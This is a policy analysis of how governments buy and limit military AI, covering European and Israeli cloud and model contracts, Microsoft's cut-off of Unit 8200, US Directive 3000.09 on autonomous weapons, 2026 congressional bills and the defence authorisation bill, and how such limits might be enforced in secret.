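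The German parliament has an unusually direct say in defence purchases. Its budget committee must approve any contract worth more than €25 million, so elected members can question the terms before the government signs. In February 2026 the committee approved first orders for attack drones from Helsing and a younger rival, Stark, worth roughly €270 million each, which gives the armed forces two competing suppliers from the start.

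But a German company may still be subject to foreign influence. Stark's investors include the American billionaire Peter Thiel, whose involvement worried some German politicians. And the armed forces' IT company turned to Google for cloud computing in 2025, though it will run the system in its own data centres, cut off from Google's public network.

### Britain and NATO buy from Palantir

Britain has chosen American suppliers more openly. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir, which promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. In December the ministry gave Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without competitive bidding. It also signed a £400 million cloud contract with Google.

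Britain officially sets its own limits on military AI through a 2022 policy, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Palantir is unlikely to object to a lawful use, since its chief executive has urged other technology companies to comply with the Pentagon. The developer of a language model inside Palantir's product is more likely to object, as happened in the United States. The ministry also gave up its best opportunity to ask rival bidders for better terms when it awarded the contract without a competition.

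NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. It completed the purchase six months after stating its requirements, which is very fast for the alliance. NATO's principles require members to use AI lawfully and to keep humans responsible for it. But the members' laws differ, so 32 governments may have to agree on what a shared tool is allowed to do.

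Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic in February 2026 could have affected these buyers too. As worded, it would have barred Palantir from offering Claude to Britain or NATO, even if both had wanted it. The boycott had no legal basis, but for a few weeks Hegseth claimed the power to decide which models an ally's contractor could use.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military shows what can happen when a foreign supplier enforces its own terms. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's officers could play back and analyse the mobile calls of an entire population. According to The Guardian's next report, reprinted by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s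 use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, people in the unit summed up the project as "a million calls an hour".

The project began after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that the unit had concluded its own infrastructure could not handle so many calls. According to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel*, the Guardian also reported that the system had helped prepare airstrikes.

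Israel's defence ministry used Azure on Microsoft's standard commercial terms. Microsoft says those terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The ban protects civilians in any country, unlike Anthropic's restriction, which protects only Americans.

Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had reviewed Israel's use of its technology by interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After The Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The lawyers did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, but studied Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Information in these records about the ministry's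 use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands supported parts of The Guardian's account.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and did not cut off the rest of the military. The company says in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

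Sources told The Guardian that the unit moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes of data, out of the Netherlands in early August, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Unnamed Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the military had lost no operational capability. They had reason to play down any damage, but the early transfer makes their claim plausible. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

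Microsoft also learned of the problem late. Unit 8200 had been using Azure for the project since 2022, and Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

Some of Microsoft's own employees may have been able to tell it how the ministry was using its technology. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after investigators examined a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about that use. Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and a review of how it manages security clearances abroad. Employees with clearances may not be allowed to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation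 into Israel's military use* notes that the final report does not mention the departures and that nobody examined the contents of the data.

Microsoft presumably did not intend the cut-off to affect the American prosecution of a Gazan man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, but The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that it is complicating the case. The defendant has asked the court to stop authenticating six recordings that prosecutors want to use against him.

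Berger, a former law clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, sees a useful role for companies in such cases, because courts tend to defer to the government on security and agencies rarely restrain themselves. But he asks where a company should stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, it might also have to object to the same officers writing their reports in Word. Microsoft has not gone that far. Globes reports that Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft now supplies mainly simple products such as desktop software. Both sides reportedly want to renew a smaller contract at the end of 2026.

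### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

Israel had already protected itself against such a cut-off by its other cloud suppliers. In 2021 it awarded Google and Amazon a $1.2 billion contract known as Project Nimbus. Leaked finance ministry documents, described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, indicate that the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms, and that they face heavy financial penalties if they do. Israel may use any service they offer as long as it obeys Israeli law, respects copyright and does not resell the technology.

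This amounts to an "any lawful use" clause with a guarantee of continued service, which is roughly what the Pentagon wanted from its AI suppliers five years later. Israel got it through a tender, and the companies' willingness to accept the terms was reportedly one reason they beat Microsoft. A state that announces its conditions while several companies are still competing may not need to threaten any of them. This approach depends on at least one bidder agreeing to the conditions, and the size of the contract strengthened Israel's bargaining position.

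But a contract cannot override the law of the supplier's own country. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can make a US cloud company hand over data stored abroad, and a court can forbid the company to tell its customer. According to the leaked documents, Israel required a secret signal in such cases. The company would pay Israel a sum based on the dialling code of the country that received the data: 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Israeli officials acknowledged that their demands "might collide" with American law.

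Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's finance ministry denied that it makes companies break the law. Nobody has shown that either company ever sent the signal.

### When the supplier's government sets the limit

A foreign government can quickly interrupt a commercial service, as Ukraine found in March 2025. The Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine to press it towards peace talks. Maxar, an American satellite company, then followed its government's decision and suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government programme that provides Maxar's images. Access returned within days, after Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal.

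Ukraine has adopted military technology from almost anyone who offers it. Palantir began supplying software for free in 2022, and foreign donors have paid for AI-guided drones from Helsing and others. A government under invasion can hardly spend months negotiating usage terms. But Ukraine also built its own battlefield management system, Delta, which collects reports from drones, sensors and troops on one map. Ukraine owns the system that combines this information, even though foreign companies can limit some of the tools it uses, as SpaceX has done with Starlink.

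An ally that buys an American frontier model faces similar risks. The US government could order the supplier to serve American users first when computing power is short, or use export controls to block the ally's access to a new version. Neither an "any lawful use" clause nor good relations with the supplier would prevent this.

### Did the American dispute change European thinking?

Europeans were worried about dependence well before Hegseth's ultimatum. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not cut off services to the court itself. In June a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

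The dates of the purchases suggest that the dispute did not cause them. France notified Mistral of its contract on 16 December 2025, ten weeks before Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, and Britain signed with Palantir the same month. According to Army Recognition, France chose Mistral to avoid dependence on American technology and exposure to American data laws.

The dispute clearly changed how European companies present themselves. Mensch distanced himself from the "ideologues" who would tell soldiers what they may do, and promised customers "total sovereignty" over how they operate their weapons. He made another argument for a European supplier when he answered Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical of May 2026 called for binding requirements on autonomous weapons. He said that Europe needs its own capabilities because it has threatening adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur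 Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare*, which traces this case for military AI back to the war in Ukraine.

Mistral benefits commercially from such arguments, so they are weak evidence of what governments think. The French procurement agency's new clauses are better evidence of a change in policy, but slow domestic contractors may have prompted them as much as the Pentagon did. Berger predicted in October 2025 that governments would grow more cautious about foreign companies if cut-offs became common. That seems right, although Israel's defence units moved to two other American clouds after losing one.

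### Which arrangement leaves a state most in control?

| Buyer | Main suppliers | Form of contract | Who sets the limits on use | In a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Three-year framework agreement | The French government | The ministry can keep running its copy; Mistral can withhold new models |
| Germany | Helsing and Stark for drones, Google for cloud | Large orders need parliamentary approval | The German government | The armed forces can shift drone orders between companies |
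| Britain | Palantir, Google | Palantir contract awarded without competition | The British government, and possibly model developers | Unclear |
| NATO | Palantir | Purchase by a NATO agency | NATO and its members | Unclear |
| Ukraine | Its own Delta system, Palantir, SpaceX, Helsing | Donations, purchases and local development | Ukraine, its suppliers and the US government | A supplier or Washington can suspend a service |
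| Israel, with Microsoft | Microsoft | Standard commercial terms | Israel and Microsoft | Microsoft cut off some services |
| Israel, with Google and Amazon | Google, Amazon | Tender on Israel's conditions | Israel | The companies may not suspend service |

A country's protection from a sudden cut-off seems to depend more on where the model runs than on the supplier's nationality. France is in a strong position mainly because it runs Mistral's models on its own machines. If Britain ran a copy of an American model on its own network, it would be nearly as safe. A domestic company that hosted the model itself could still switch it off, though its government could more easily take it to court or change the law.

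Open-weight models give a state the most control over the models it already has. Grogan adds that a state with the weights does not have to worry about the supplier going bankrupt or about getting security clearances for the supplier's staff. France can also rely on a domestic supplier, Mistral, which releases the weights of many of its models and can adapt them. Most countries have no comparable company and would have to adapt an open model themselves, often a Chinese one.

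Foreign frontier suppliers offer the most capable models but leave the buyer with the least control. How much a state loses by avoiding them depends on the task. A slightly weaker model is good enough to translate manuals or draft a procurement contract, and a headquarters can probably tolerate a few more mistakes in a summary that an officer will check. In cyber defence, however, an attacker with a better model may find a flaw that the defender's model missed. A European state could sensibly use Mistral for daily staff work and an American model to find flaws in its software, but it would then depend on a foreign company, and on Washington, for the task where a weaker model is the greatest disadvantage.

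## Could legislation settle the limits instead?

During their dispute, Emil Michael said Congress's laws already set the limits, while Dario Amodei wanted Congress to write new laws. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (June 2026) includes essays by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the authority to set the limits "belongs with Congress", not with the executive alone. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, also wants Congress to watch closely, but reports a growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by its rules.

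A law would apply whichever model the Pentagon bought, so the Pentagon could not get around a limit by switching to a rival supplier, as it can when one company refuses a use. Planners would also have one set of rules to learn instead of the patchwork of company policies that Palmer Luckey warned about.

The public's preference is less clear. The YouGov/Economist result that Wiblin cites compares support for company limits only with support for leaving the decision to the military, so it does not show how many people would rather have Congress decide.

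### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by a person once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. The directive permits both kinds, as long as their design lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

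This does not require a person to approve each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a "flexible term" with no fixed meaning for every situation. Some flexibility is sensible, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has less time to wait for a person than a drone that hunts vehicles. But flexibility also makes a breach hard to prove. An expert named Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

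Suppose the army wants a drone that circles over a stretch of the front for two hours, looks for one model of enemy tank and attacks any it finds without an operator's approval. The drone is autonomous under the directive, because the operator has chosen a type of target and left the drone to find the individual tanks.

Three officials have to approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Testers then have to show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it, perhaps with decoys. If the drone cannot finish an attack within its set time and area, it must stop or request an operator's input. Before the army can use the drone, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman have to approve it again, this time with the under secretary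 for acquisition. If the software later changes how the drone operates, testers have to evaluate it again.

All these reviewers work for the Pentagon, including Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need".

A drone that passes the directive's procedure may destroy a tank and its crew without any person having seen the tank. The directive therefore allows the kind of weapon that Anthropic would not support, provided the Pentagon follows the procedure. If the drone ran on a frontier model, a supplier that had signed an "any lawful use" clause could object only if the Pentagon skipped the procedure or broke some other law.

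The secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote. NSPM-11 ordered a revision within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what it changed. Horowitz thought an update made sense because the technology is moving so fast, but that its value would depend entirely on its content. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a June letter how the new version would protect American troops and others from autonomous weapons. The defence committees should learn what changed before the public does, because a fiscal year 2024 law requires the Pentagon to brief them within 30 days of any change.

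### Three bills and one drone

Several Democratic senators introduced bills on military AI in early June. The table shows how three of those bills, the directive, and the two chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill would treat the tank-hunting drone.

| Rule | May the army use the drone? | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after review | Senior Pentagon officials | Pentagon policy; revision ordered in June 2026 |
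| Gillibrand's bill | No, unless Congress approves that weapon | Congress | Sent to committee on 2 June |
| Kelly's bill | Yes, if it passes certification | The Pentagon's test director | Sent to committee on 4 June; the Senate defence bill took in large parts |
| Schiff's bill | Yes, after review, but probably not once it loses its radio link | Senior Pentagon officials and a named commander | Sent to committee on 8 June |
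| Senate committee's defence bill | Yes, after review against more detailed standards | The Pentagon | Committee approved it in June |
| House defence bill | The Pentagon would decide in an updated policy | The Pentagon | House passed it in July |

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the strictest bill. It would ban autonomous weapons with a few exceptions, mainly for defence. Supervised systems could defend bases and crewed ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fired at objects and not people. That would cover Michael's example of a laser defending a base against a drone swarm. His example of a hypersonic missile fits less well if the missile is aimed at a city. The bill has a separate exception for intercepting "surface-to-air missiles", but those are fired at aircraft. This may be a drafting mistake, which Congress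 would have to correct before anyone relied on the law.

For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to ask Congress for permission. The request would explain in a classified annex why a weapon under closer human control could not do the job. Each chamber's committee would have 20 days to act before the proposal moved on without it, and the Senate could debate it for at most ten hours. Approval would last three years. Elected legislators would decide on each weapon directly, but an army at war might need an answer before they finished.

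Gillibrand would also regulate AI that recommends targets for people to approve. The directive's senior review and Anthropic's restriction do little to control such systems. Before the military used one in operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had been through realistic testing and legal review, and that it kept adequate logs. If that rule had applied to Maven before the strike on the school in Minab, investigators would have had better records. It probably would not have prevented the strike, because the target database was outdated.

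Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require a named commander to be accountable for every attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. It would also bar a drone that had lost its radio link from attacking targets that no operator had already selected. The tank-hunting drone would probably have to stop attacking when the enemy jammed its link, although army lawyers might argue that the operator had "selected" every tank of that model in advance. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones, so the stricter reading would remove much of the drone's value.

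Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would leave the decision to the director of operational test and evaluation, who would have to certify each weapon that works without human supervision. Commanders would have to be able to supervise the weapon and stop it "when appropriate given system design". That phrase is a large loophole, because the army could build a drone with no radio link and then argue that its design made supervision inappropriate. The director may also lack the staff to judge weapons strictly. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

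### Surveillance at home

Gillibrand's bill would also go further than Anthropic's second restriction in some respects. The Pentagon could not use AI to match the identity of a US person in the United States across datasets, map that person's movements and contacts, assign them a risk score or keep a dossier on them. Building such profiles from purchased records would be illegal whether they covered ten Americans or ten million, so nobody would have to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance.

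One exception allows AI to identify a specific and credible threat to military personnel or bases. An official could try to invoke it against a protest outside an air base, though he would need evidence of a threat, not just a crowd. Another provision, on purchased data, applies only where the "primary purpose" is to get around existing legal protections. Since the Pentagon says few of those protections apply to purchases, that provision would add little by itself. The bill binds only the Pentagon and its agencies, so the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security could still build the same profiles.

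The Senate committee put a shorter ban in its defence bill, which would forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang finds its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. A broad ban with few details might give Pentagon lawyers more room for interpretation than a narrow one that names each forbidden step.

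### Retaliation against suppliers

Gillibrand's and Kelly's bills would both regulate how the military uses AI. Neither addresses what the military may do to a company that declines to help, so the power Hegseth used to exclude Anthropic would not change.

Congress could settle much of that with a short amendment to the 2018 supply chain law. The amendment could limit "manipulate" to deception or sabotage, as Judge Henderson read it, or confirm the majority's broader reading. Congress could also require the risk assessment to come from an official who was not negotiating with the company. Either change would still let the Pentagon buy from other companies.

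Gillibrand does offer a better way to address the technical risk behind the designation. Frontier suppliers would have to report tampering with a model's training data or the theft of its weights within 72 hours, and newly discovered dangerous behaviour, such as deception, within seven days. The Pentagon would then have to tell Congress. The duty would apply to OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic, but it would not stop a supplier from deliberately hiding something.

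### The annual defence bill

These bills were unlikely to pass on their own. Congress usually makes defence policy through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a large bill it passes every year.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Most of its rules on autonomous weapons came from a bill that senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted them. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the Pentagon keep records of how weapons chose targets. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the draft also lists prohibited uses and would set up a central store of incident reports. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but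 not from choosing nuclear targets, although Gillibrand wanted to ban both.

Liang reports that the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so it was not opposed to autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review.

The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and identify which people are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. The full House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The next day, senators withdrew a motion to take up theirs (BillTrack50, 2026).

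On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text, which both chambers still had to pass. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes new autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Negotiators often weaken or drop a committee's provisions, so the June drafts are evidence of what each committee wanted but don't guarantee what the final law will contain.

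Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so Gillibrand, Schiff and Kelly would have to reintroduce theirs. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who can call hearings and issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale, in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026), expects them to do both on AI. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat and the obvious candidate to lead it, so even if the negotiators dropped the rules he wrote, they could return in next year's bill.

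President Trump could still veto any limits Congress passed, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the defence bill, but to do the same over AI limits, several members of his own party would have to vote against him.

The Pentagon may also act without waiting for a law. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November under which the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. Delegating powers he already has may well be legal, but the plan suggests that officials do not intend to let a slow Congress delay them.

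### The talks at the United Nations

International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat, in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026), reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

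The conference works by consensus, so one government can block the result. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict how a state watches its own citizens. The decision may be most useful for producing shared definitions that Congress and other legislatures can borrow.

### Who could enforce a limit in secret?

A statute still has to be enforced, and because much military use of AI is classified, the supplier, the courts and the public may all be unaware that someone has broken it.

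Congress has relied mainly on reporting requirements. The Pentagon must send it annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and the 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason and expected duration, though it may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring another notice if a waiver lasts longer than planned. Committee members can hear the secret details and cut a programme's funding, which makes them the only outsiders with real power over it, but they can rarely tell the public what they know. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not explain further, and the phone records programme he was referring to stayed secret for two more years.

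Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, have the necessary security clearances and can demand documents. In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of a planned strike over Signal, a commercial messaging app. But an inspector general can only recommend action, and Hegseth kept his job. The secretary can also block an inquiry into certain sensitive operations, although Congress must then be told. In January 2025, Trump had dismissed the previous Pentagon inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reverse them.

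Private auditors would be more independent of the president but would see less. They need clearances from the government they are auditing, and the auditors in the White House Accord answer to the companies. The Pentagon is developing its own assessments, as the 2026 defence law requires, but does not have to finish them until January 2028. The assessments need not cover systems with fewer than 500 users a year, so they could miss a tool that a few dozen officers use to choose targets.

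The two sides could agree in advance on a panel of people with security clearances to decide contract disputes. In an emergency, the Pentagon could act first and explain its decision to the panel within, say, two days. The panel's ruling would have little effect if the Pentagon could ignore it and no court could hear the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a judge from deciding such a case, neither side may get relief. A supplier in that position could not make the Pentagon comply, though it could stop working with it.

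A court that meets in secret could do more. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already hears objections from companies, such as Yahoo's unsuccessful 2008 challenge to an order to hand over communications without individual warrants. But the court usually hears only from the government. Congress could give a similar court power over military AI contracts and appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue against the Pentagon.

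Someone would still have to notice the breach and bring the case. OpenAI has staff with security clearances who might notice one, while Anthropic could not see how Claude Gov was being used. Kelly's bill would let operators of autonomous weapons and military AI report concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal. If Congress extended that protection to concerns about legality, an analyst told to compile files on protesters could take the matter to the court, even if the supplier never learned of it.
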